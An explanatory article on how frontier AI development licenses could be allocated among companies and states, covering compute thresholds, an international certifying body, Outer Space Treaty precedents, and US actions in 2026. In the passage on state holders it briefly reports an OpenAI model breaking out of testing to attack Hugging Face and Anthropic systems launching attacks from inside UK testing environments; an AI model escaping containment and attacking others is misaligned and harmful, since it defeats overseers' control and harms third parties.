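# Allocating frontier AI development licenses among states and companies

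## What a frontier AI license is and what it means to allocate one

A frontier AI license is permission from a public authority to train or release an AI model above a set threshold, which the law otherwise forbids. The organizations that would need one are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Several proposals use a compute threshold, which is an amount of training computation measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A regulator can estimate computation before a model exists but can test the model's capability only afterwards.

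As of December 2026, no international body issues licenses for frontier AI development. If states created such a body, it or the national regulators under it would have to allocate the licenses, which means deciding who may hold one, how many to issue, how to choose among qualified applicants and what to offer states that receive none.

### How a license differs from other kinds of oversight

Governments have several instruments for supervising a risky industry, and writers on AI policy often fail to distinguish them. In 2023, the White House listed registration, certification and licensing as separate tools in a question about AI oversight, which the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) answered. A simple way to tell them apart is by what a developer may do while waiting for the authority's reply.

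| Instrument | What the developer does | While the authority is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Puts its name and activity on an official list | It may go ahead |
| Notification | Tells the authority about a particular training run or release | It may go ahead |
| Audit | Opens its practices to an outside examiner | It may go ahead, unless another rule makes the findings a condition |
| Certification | Seeks a finding that it meets a standard | It may go ahead, unless the law makes the certificate compulsory |
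| License | Applies for permission | It must wait |

In practice, licensing overlaps with registration and certification. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes a licensing system as one in which developers register with a government body and then follow the practices it sets. Taken literally, this describes only registration and rules of conduct. A licensing system must also include the power to refuse a license, which Smith's examples do include. Compulsory certification is also close to licensing. The EU's AI Act already requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI, as the forum post *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* points out.

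Sometimes the license belongs to someone other than the developer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, the Department of Commerce would license outside auditors to assess developers' practices, and developers would not need a license themselves. The department would intervene directly only when a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

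Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something closer to a veto in November 2026. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models, and the government could block a release, or even internal training, if it found the risk unacceptable. Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that Amodei presents his principles as a minimum for legislation. Even if a veto and a license rest on the same tests, a developer facing a slow official can proceed under a veto but must wait under a license.

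### What an authority could license

Smith divides the making of a frontier model into assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it, and a law could require a license for any of these stages. In his example, Microsoft would hold a license for the data centers in which training may take place. OpenAI would apply for a second license to train a model in one of them, and later for a third to offer the finished model to customers. A law could instead require a single license before development begins and attach conditions to it throughout, which amounts to licensing the developer. Or it could require a license only at release and make it depend on how the developer trained the model. Smith thinks licensing only the release would leave a gap, since a rival country could steal a model from a badly secured cluster before the developer had applied to release it.

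*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a similar scheme with numerical thresholds. A developer would need a training license for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. Cloud providers and data centers operating above 10^17 FLOP per second would need a compute license, with duties to track their hardware and know their customers. Firms that build on an approved model would need an application license. Approval would be automatic if the application adds no significant capability, so for many holders this license would work much like a notification. The regulator could revoke licenses, delete systems and pursue offenders under criminal law. In the American version of the brief, ControlAI suggests that industry fees could fund the scheme.

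Of the first two thresholds, the one for compute would cover far more organizations than the one for training. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips deliver 10^17 FLOP per second, the compute threshold. A data center running at that speed would need 10^25 ÷ 10^17 = 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training threshold. The compute license would therefore cover many facilities that could never train a frontier model alone, which makes sense if the aim is to stop a developer from splitting one training run across many small sites.

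People disagree about whether to license AI models themselves or only their uses. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), advocates of rules on uses want developers to be free to experiment without burdensome licensing, while advocates of rules on models would rather put the burden on developers than on users. Carnegie itself thinks rules on uses can be just as onerous as rules on models, and often more so.

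What a cap on licenses limits depends on whether each license covers a developer, a training run, or a data center. Six developer licenses would let six organizations train as many models as the license conditions allow. Six training licenses a year could all go to two companies. Six data-center licenses would go to the owners of the buildings, and developers would then compete for space inside them. Limiting how many organizations work at the frontier therefore requires a cap on the number of licensed developers.

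### Eligibility and rationing

An authority must first decide who is eligible, which it does by publishing entry criteria, such as a security standard, and checking each applicant against them. If the criteria are absolute, everyone who meets them gets a license regardless of how many others do, as with driving tests. ControlAI's scheme appears to work this way, since the brief sets requirements but doesn't specify a number of licenses.

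An authority has to ration licenses only when more applicants meet its criteria than its cap allows. The cap is a fixed maximum number of licenses in force at one time. If the cap is six and four applicants qualify, all four get a license and two places stay empty. If nine qualify, the authority must turn away three developers that have met every requirement, including the safety test, and it needs a second rule to choose them. That rule could be an auction, a lottery, comparative scoring or a preference for incumbents (the developers already at the frontier when licensing begins). None of these can replace the entry criteria, since a lottery among unsafe developers, for example, would give a license to an unsafe developer.

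A relative criterion, which judges applicants against each other, rations licenses even if no cap is announced. If applicants must rank in the top half for security, half will fail however good they all are, and one company's improvement can push out another. An absolute standard, such as security good enough to stop a state-backed thief, avoids this because each applicant can meet it regardless of how the others perform. A "best current practice" requirement is partly relative. Every applicant can meet it by matching the leader, but the leader can raise the standard by improving its own security.

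A standard that costs a billion dollars to meet will leave few license holders, but it does not ration licenses in the strict sense, because any developer that spends the money passes. Smith warns that sprawling and complex burdens could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies. The remedy is cheaper compliance or public help with its cost, since a fairer method of choosing among those who pass would not help a company that cannot afford to apply.

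Radio regulators have to limit licenses because two stations on the same frequency in the same place interfere with each other. Training runs do not interfere in this way. Developers compete for chips and electricity, but a market can allocate those. A cap on the number of frontier developers would therefore be a political choice, and the licensing authority would owe the qualified applicants it refused a reason for the cap.

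### Licensing beside the alternatives

Licensing several developers keeps some competition and lets a public body impose conditions before harm occurs. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball, a former White House official who helped draft the Trump administration's AI strategy, argues that the risks of a general-purpose technology are too broad for a single licensing body, that industry and its opponents would both put political pressure on that body, and that the power to license would be too concentrated. In the United States, a license might also conflict with the First Amendment if courts treat models or their outputs as speech. The law would then need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and the government would have to justify each refusal. Under those requirements, refusing a developer because no licenses are left seems harder to defend than refusing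 one on safety grounds.

A ban removes the allocation problem by giving permission to nobody. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues that no technical solution in sight would let humans stay in control of systems vastly more capable than themselves. If that is right, no applicant could honestly qualify for a license to build such a system. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* puts the ban into legal form, with thresholds that its drafters call guesses. It concedes that states might first prefer smaller steps that keep a later shutdown possible. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two academics who propose a temporary ban, which would halt the training of new models for about ten years by having factories make only chips that run existing ones. ControlAI would combine a ban with licensing, prohibiting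 superintelligence and requiring a license for training above its threshold.

A single international project, such as the one the philosopher William MacAskill has proposed, in effect caps licenses at one, with states as joint owners. This avoids choosing among rival developers, but the members still have to agree on who pays, who votes and who may use the model. Some of Ball's objections to a national takeover of AI companies are also relevant here. He notes that foreigners make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier companies, and doubts that taxpayers would accept spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. An international project could ease the staffing problem, but its members would still have to persuade their taxpayers to share the cost of the data centers.

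Under unlicensed competition, anyone who can raise the money and buy the chips can enter, so investors decide who develops frontier AI. Its defenders point to America's success with computers, software and the internet under light regulation. Ball accepts that history but thinks AI is different. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* disputes the legal premise that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards. Insurance, bonds and compensation funds all rely on that premise, but nobody can pay for a catastrophe. Licensing in one country would not end the competition either. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI*, written in the summer of 2026, said that China's best models were only months behind America's and that most were open-weight, meaning that anyone can run or modify them. This competition from abroad is the main practical reason for wanting an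 international authority.

### From the licensing calls of 2023 to autumn 2026

The modern proposals date from 2023. In July of that year, a group from universities, think tanks and industry published the white paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. According to some of its co-authors, writing in Lawfare, it introduced the term "frontier" for highly capable models that could severely threaten public safety and global security. The paper held that voluntary certification would probably not suffice without government intervention, such as licensing or a supervisory authority with power to punish violations. Smith recounts that Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a framework with a licensing regime for advanced models. Smith's own analysis covers American law and agencies and deals with the conditions of a license, but sets no limit on how many to issue.

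Later proposals added an international layer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggested national pre-approvals, harmonized and monitored by an International AI Agency and backed by an agreement on advanced chips modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposed a treaty with a compute threshold, above which developers would face audits of their models, security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Under either plan, a world body could approve and monitor national licensing bodies without having to issue every license itself.

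By the autumn of 2026 the calls had multiplied. In September, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) urged international legal efforts to regulate AI. In October, the Common Dreams article asked Congress to create a public licensing system before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). This would amount to a release license from the importing states. It would not need U.S. or Chinese consent, but it also would not restrict training.

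Just Security's *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) uses game theory to argue for cooperation between the two leading AI powers. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain AI development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify, report and audit. Any international licensing plan depends on their being right about verification, because neither the US nor China is likely to refuse permission to its own companies unless it can see the other doing the same. Verification would not settle which companies get permission.

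### What exists in December 2026

The European Union has the clearest standing powers. Under its AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. The Commission can demand information and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, but developers do not need its permission before training.

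The United States has no licensing statute for frontier developers, although Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* described the government's control of model releases in June 2026 as a de facto licensing scheme. On September 29, six AI and chip companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step toward a standard of self-regulation. The Common Dreams article treated self-regulation as equivalent to no regulation. They agree that the document is voluntary,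 which determines its place in the table above, since companies do not need a permission that they could lose by breaking it.

A binding American AI law would be hard to enact. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives after the November elections. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. But President Trump opposes binding AI regulation, and overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives.

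Talks between the United States and China have produced communication channels and statements of intent. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at their Washington summit in September on a mechanism for communicating about AI incidents and on a dialogue about AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump also told reporters that the United States had a lead of a year or more, would not be "putting on brakes," and did not want to open its technology to China.

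The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content, timing or application. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported one specific from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent's point concerns the use of AI in war, which is separate from licensing its development. None of these accounts mentions a shared compute threshold,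 a common inspector or a limit on developers. Washington had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips three days before the meeting. The two presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

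## Companies, states and partnerships as license holders

Any international licensing system would have to define who can hold a license. As far as the public knows, companies run every frontier AI project, so a company is the obvious candidate. But a license could also go to a company backed by a state, to a state agency, or to a partnership between governments and companies. The choice affects who answers for a breach of the license conditions, who takes the profit, and who controls the model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

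| Holder | Who answers for a breach | Who controls the weights | Who takes the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company, licensed directly | The company, to the licensing authority | The company | Shareholders, after tax |
| Company sponsored by its state | The company to its state, and the state to other states | The company, under its state's security and export rules | Shareholders, after tax |
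| State agency | The state | The state | The public treasury |
| Public-private partnership | Whoever the agreement names | Usually the leading state, which may pass copies to its partners | The partners, in agreed shares |

An authority that licenses a company directly can withdraw the license, but it has no police to enforce that decision at a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia. Only the government there can shut the data center down, and under direct licensing that government has made no commitment to do so.

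A state that sponsors a license holder answers to other states for the holder's conduct, as states already do for the companies they sponsor in seabed mining. The company still runs the project and earns the money, while its own government inspects it and punishes violations. If a state agency holds the license, the government has to enforce the rules against itself. Partnerships can divide these roles however they like, so a licensing authority should require at least one state to answer for the whole project.

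### Certifying the state and licensing the company

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed version of the sponsored-company model. It proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify states and leave the licensing of companies to them. The proposal is modeled on the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering. The aviation body, for example, writes standards for pilots' licenses, but national authorities issue the licenses.

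The IAIO would first agree on minimum standards with national regulators. A state would then write the standards into its law, and the IAIO would check both the law and the state's ability to enforce it. Once certified, the state would license frontier models above a threshold (a suggested 10^24 FLOP, to be adjusted over time), firms that train with large amounts of computing power, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. A licensed data center could not sell computing power to an unlicensed firm.

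Certified states would enforce the scheme through trade. They would refuse imports of products that contain AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states chips. The proposal also suggests making these restrictions a condition of certification. Normally each state hopes that another will punish a violator, but if every member's law already requires the punishment, states have to act to avoid imposing it. The proposal acknowledges that if a few large markets left, many others could follow. That is a serious weakness for frontier AI, because the United States and China have most of the developers and are also the hardest countries to cut off. The threat would work best on smaller states, which have few frontier developers to regulate.

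Trager and colleagues leave inspection to national regulators partly to protect trade secrets. An inspector who examines a model closely enough to judge its safety may learn how the company built it. States without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect for them, but would still impose any penalties themselves. The drawback is that rivals must trust a regulator they do not control. In aviation, the United States deals with this by assessing foreign regulators itself, and it can bar a country's airlines if that country's regulator falls short. Trager and colleagues suggest that states with frontier developers could do the same for AI.

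The IAIO design has no cap on the number of licenses, and adding one would change it considerably. If the world agreed on six licenses and the IAIO certified the United States, China and Britain, the American regulator could still license six companies and the Chinese regulator another six. To enforce the cap, the IAIO would have to give each state a quota, or keep a central register on which a national license takes effect only if fewer than six are already in force. Under quotas, states would negotiate over the licenses before any company applied. If the IAIO kept a register instead, it would be refusing companies that their own governments had approved, although the design was meant to leave that decision to governments.

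### The precedent in space law

Since 1967, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty has made each state party responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party." According to an opinion piece in SpaceNews, the article also gives states the right to let private companies into space if they supervise them. The piece compares this permission to a driver's license, which a state can revoke only with due process.

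The word "continuing" would be useful in an AI treaty's supervision requirement because developers keep changing their models after the main training run, by training them further or connecting them to new tools. A state that checked a developer's plans once and then left the developer alone would not meet that requirement.

Unlike the IAIO plan, the Outer Space Treaty creates no body to judge whether a state supervises its companies well, and relies partly on liability. Under Article VII, a state that launches an object, pays for the launch or provides the launch site is liable for damage to other states, which gives it a reason to be careful. Liability suits AI less well than satellites, because investigators can usually identify a piece of a satellite and its owner but may never trace an attack to a stolen copy of a particular model, and because no state could pay for a catastrophe. An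 AI treaty would therefore need a way to check a state's supervision before any damage occurs, as the IAIO would.

### The argument for state holders

Supporters of state control argue that governments can protect model weights better than companies can. Belfield ranks a national project above a private one on security because a government can vet its staff, require citizenship and make people work in sealed rooms without their phones. In 2024, he wrote that no AI company had security likely to stop criminal gangs or disloyal employees. But a government can impose most of these measures on companies as license conditions, as it does on defense contractors. State projects also leak, and Belfield himself recalls that Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist on the Manhattan Project, passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, and that Americans spied for it too.

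Recent incidents don't settle whether companies or states would be better license holders, because they have involved both. In *Locked Down*, an essay on the US government's growing control of AI, Leicht cites an OpenAI model that broke out of testing and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He also cites attacks that Anthropic's systems launched from inside the testing environments of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

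Legitimacy is a stronger argument for giving licenses to states at home than abroad. Few people would accept a handful of executives making decisions that could affect all of humanity. A democratic government at least has a mandate from its voters, but foreigners don't vote for it. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that a nationalized American project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's people who live elsewhere.

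Treaties bind states directly, but they can also reach companies through their governments, as Article VI shows, so states don't need to hold the licenses themselves. State ownership might make the duties harder to enforce. If a company breaks the rules, its government can close the project and remain in good standing, but if a government agency breaks them, other governments have to punish a state, and few would try that with the United States or China.

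Belfield thinks a national project would alarm rivals more than a private one and carry a greater risk of misuse against the state's own citizens. Leicht worries that a government with the most capable AI could use it to monitor and block every other developer, making its control permanent. He expects governments to take more control anyway, and wants them to divide that control between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies.

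### The argument for private holders

Companies know how to build frontier models, while governments have little recent experience of anything similar. According to Trager and colleagues, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. A government could acquire the expertise by buying the companies, but Belfield estimates that this would cost trillions of dollars at market prices. However, a company that is good at building a model isn't necessarily good at containing it.

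A second argument for private ownership is that it keeps the most capable AI separate from armed force, since companies have no armies. If a state held both, fewer people would be able to refuse its orders.

This separation is weaker than it looks. Bostrom describes how the US government controls defense contractors it doesn't own. It is their main customer, decides who gets a security clearance, places its own employees in their facilities, and can force them to put its orders first. It could treat an AI company the same way, and Leicht thinks the industry is already close to a "public-private partnership in all but name." Under private ownership, however, directors, employees and courts might still object. To preserve this check, a license could require the holder to report any government demand for its model weights to the licensing authority.

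A company sponsored by a state looks like the best default license holder. Other states can hold the sponsoring state responsible, and the operator stays separate from the supervisor. A strict government could get most of the benefits of state ownership through supervision.

### Open global investment and the allied partnership

Bostrom's model would keep companies in charge but spread their ownership. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and sell shares to investors worldwide. Foreign governments, even rival ones, could also buy shares, up to perhaps 20% for any one country. The host government would set safety rules and could stop a release or a training run. In return, it would promise not to nationalize the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom describes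 this as close to the status quo and doesn't claim much confidence in it. He hopes that powerful people abroad would rather protect a company they partly own than race against it or sabotage it.

He also argues that shareholding would be fairer than nationalization, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates that the coefficient for world stock ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. If a fraction p of the world's people own a project equally and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is 1 − p. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so a nationalized American project would have a coefficient of 1 − 0.042 = 0.958, meaning its ownership would be more unequal than world stock ownership.

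A larger group of states does better under the same formula. If their citizens made up more than a tenth of humanity and owned the project equally, the project would score below 0.90. The United States, the European Union and Japan together have more than a tenth of the world's population. Bostrom's calculation is therefore an argument against a single state as license holder, but not against an alliance.

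Belfield proposes an alliance between the US government, its allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth, and the leading Western AI and chip companies. The partners would share the cost of a very large computing cluster, start with a pilot project and pay for each new generation only if the last one went well. Companies could profit from the models. Allies would get access over the internet, or a licensed body in each country would receive the weights. Belfield compares the alliance to the F-35 fighter program, in which a country's contribution affected how much technology it received and how soon. He notes that the program is notorious for delays and overspending.

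He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind a national project, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgments, and he says there is no consensus on them.

Several of the partnership's first-place rankings depend on allies being able to restrain the United States, yet Belfield expects Washington to make the final decisions. The clusters would be on American soil, under American guard. Allies could object or leave, but they wouldn't have formal votes like the members of the satellite consortium Intelsat. If they left after the model was built, the United States would still have it. A licensing authority should therefore treat this partnership as an American holder with foreign investors, unless the allies get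 a real veto. Belfield also excludes China because of the risk of espionage, so China would want a license of its own.

### State shareholders, party direction and foreign data centers

Whether a government that owns 20% of a licensed company controls it depends on the votes attached to its shares. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each and founders' shares carry 1,000. If a company has 100 million ordinary shares and one million founders' shares, there are 1.1 billion votes. A government with 20 million ordinary shares would receive about 20% of the profit but cast fewer than 2% of the votes, while the founders would receive about 1% of the profit and cast 91% of the votes. The authority should look at votes, board seats and access to the weights, and treat a company as a state holder if a government controls any of them. It should also add up a government's stakes across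 companies, since a state that owned a fifth of each of the six license holders would have influence over the whole frontier.

Chinese companies raise a similar problem even when the state owns no shares in them. Chinese law provides for Communist Party organizations inside companies, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist the state's intelligence work. This matters little for responsibility, because China would answer for the company either way, but much more for the weights, which the state could demand in secret. A rule against companies that take direction from the state would probably exclude every Chinese developer, and China would then have no reason to join. The rule would also raise questions about American companies, given the US government's powers over contractors, although an American company has a better chance of fighting an order in court.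 The same duty to report demands for weights could apply to companies in both countries, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a Chinese company was complying.

A company with headquarters in one state and data centers in another needs two supervisors, because the home state can question its executives and the host state can turn off the power. Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty is a possible model. It makes both the state that arranges a launch and the state that provides the site liable for damage. For AI, the home state would license the developer, the host state would license the data center, and a training run would need both permissions. Bostrom favors spreading data centers across countries, because other governments could seize the ones on their territory if the United States broke its promises to investors. The same power would let a host state seize a dangerous model,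 so the license should specify what happens to the weights if the two states disagree.

### Military programs outside the system

Trager and colleagues limit their scheme to civilian AI, leaving out systems "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that such systems will probably need a different regulatory approach. The longer report gives three reasons for starting with civilian AI: companies lead the field, civilian rules look feasible now, and arms control is slow and often fails. Trager and colleagues hope that experience with civilian inspections will later help with military ones.

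The first reason holds only while governments stay out of frontier development, and the paper includes the qualifier "at least for now." A cap would also give governments a motive to enter. If six companies held all six licenses, a seventh could ask its defense ministry to adopt its project. The same engineers could then train the same model in the same building, outside the cap. A licensed company could also train a model legally and give the army a copy.

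National laws already contain this gap. The EU's AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defense or national-security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found similar exclusions across its sample and noted that governments often regulate military AI through unpublished rules. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a government has secret rules for military AI or none at all.

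Space law is formally broader, since Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty covers government agencies as well as companies, with no exception for armed forces. But the treaty gives states a right to visit each other's installations only on the Moon and other celestial bodies, and military satellites are in orbit, where no such right applies. Governments evidently found it easier to accept responsibility for military activities than to let rivals inspect them.

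A secret program would be hard to hide completely. Belfield estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need about five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Satellite images can reveal a site that large, but not who is using the chips or why. Secrecy at home is easier. The Manhattan Project's managers funded it through an account they hid from Congress and even from the vice president. Belfield argues that a joint project would be harder to conceal, because the allies would have to know when a training run was starting.

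He also describes a technical check in which an inspector sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer shows that a chip is in use, possibly for an undeclared training run, but reveals nothing about the computation. States could apply a compute threshold to both military and civilian training and use this check at both kinds of site. Armed forces would still have to disclose where their chips are, and they might refuse. In that case, a cap of six would limit only civilian developers, and the number of military ones would remain unknown.

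## What an applicant would have to show

A licensing authority could judge an applicant on its scale, risk management, protection of model weights, incident record, and ability to pay for harm, as well as the fitness of its owners and managers and the standing of the state that sponsors it. Bills in the US Congress contain versions of most of these criteria. In the summer of 2026, the US government controlled the release of two frontier models without publishing any criteria.

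### The United States in June 2026

President Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21 but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects." The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). On June 2, he signed a narrower order. It gave agencies until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before releasing a model (Rubin, Gass et al., *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, 2026). The National Security Agency would run classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026).

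The government formally maintained that this was not licensing. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a summary for Republican lawmakers, describes the danger as models that can find unknown software flaws and exploit them with little human help.

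Within weeks, the government had revoked public access to Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, over security fears. It also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework*, De Mooy (2026) writes that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days and that GPT-5.6 spent two weeks in restricted release. The government did not publish how it chose the organizations that had access.

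The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo that predates the episode, helps explain why the government could use export law. American rules define an export so broadly that it can include posting non-public data on the internet or showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States. The rules generally don't cover software published without restrictions, so they are poorly suited to controlling a developer that gives its weights away. The June order's disclaimer did not prevent the shutdown, because the government used a separate legal power.

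Foreign users had no say in any of this, and the group that first received GPT-5.6 included no foreign companies. By July, other governments were growing wary of Washington's apparent control over models used around the world, according to *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*. Any international system would face the same problem, since the state where a developer is based can cut off users in other countries.

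Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the supposedly voluntary order had become involuntary licensing. (The essay opens with a disclaimer that it does not give OpenAI's views.) Ball thought the risks were real and the government was right to act, but he objected that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. Without a standard, he expected officials to refuse every request. He also doubted that they could write a good one soon. The administration had hired an expert to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and fired him within days, and most of the center's remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order.

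Ball argued that delay is expensive because developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. He also argued that developers need large-scale public use to improve their safeguards, and that restricting access to a few organizations would concentrate power. He predicted that the answer would always be no, which proved too pessimistic, since both restrictions ended within three weeks. But they ended without a public standard, so the next developer still could not know what to prepare.

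De Mooy suggests publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests themselves classified. Export rules for encryption did this for decades by publishing the key lengths that needed approval. The White House, however, said in August that it would keep the framework secret. It shared an outline with a handful of companies, and more than two dozen advocates asked for its release, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. OpenAI had proposed in June that CAISI test the most capable models and recommend changes but have no power to block them. Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* reports that Ball welcomed this proposal because a civilian agency working mostly in the open would be less likely to turn testing into licensing.

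The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced on November 10, would make the reviews compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to examine a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and release would generally depend on following its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. This protects developers from delays, but it would also allow the release of a dangerous model if the reviewers fell behind. A licensing authority could instead let applicants go to court if a decision is late.

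### Scale

Laws use scale as a stand-in for danger and usually measure it by training compute, revenue or spending. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, uses 10^26 operations and adds duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also place duties on frontier developers. Under all of these laws, a developer that crosses the threshold has more to report or publish, but it can keep training without asking for permission.

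Several American proposals also use tests of scale, with consequences ranging from safety reports to a pause in training. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership*, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describe some of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) uses an earlier California bill, SB 1047, as its main example.

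| Proposal | Scale test | What the developer must do | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | More than 10^26 FLOP and, after an amendment, at least $100 million in training compute | Submit a safety plan and take reasonable care | Ball and Ramakrishnan |
| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million in training compute, and at least $500 million in revenue from the system | Keep the ability to shut the system down | Broadband Breakfast |
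| Anthropic's framework | Very large models, and more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Test models, publish safety plans and report incidents | Baker Botts |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At least 10^25 operations, adjusted every year | Pause until a new department has staff and safety rules | The Standard |
| ControlAI's training license | More than 10^25 FLOP | Wait for a license | ControlAI |

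A compute threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today and better algorithms halve that figure every year, it will take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP after three years and 6.25 × 10^24 after four. A developer could then reach the capability without crossing a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The yearly halving is only an assumption, but slower progress would delay this result, not prevent it.

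As chips get cheaper, more companies cross the same threshold, including many far behind the frontier. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more ordinary developers, and it still misses some dangerous models. A lower threshold would cover more dangerous models but also more ordinary developers, so adjusting it annually can't solve both problems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan give OpenAI's o1-mini as an example of a model that such a threshold would miss. This small model, released in 2024, beat many frontier models at math and coding but almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Models of this type do better when they have more computing time to answer a question, and a training threshold doesn't count that time. Training compute is also hard to define. Regulators would have to decide whether to include things such as failed runs or the computation that produced artificial training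 data. Developers would have a reason to choose whichever method kept them below the threshold.

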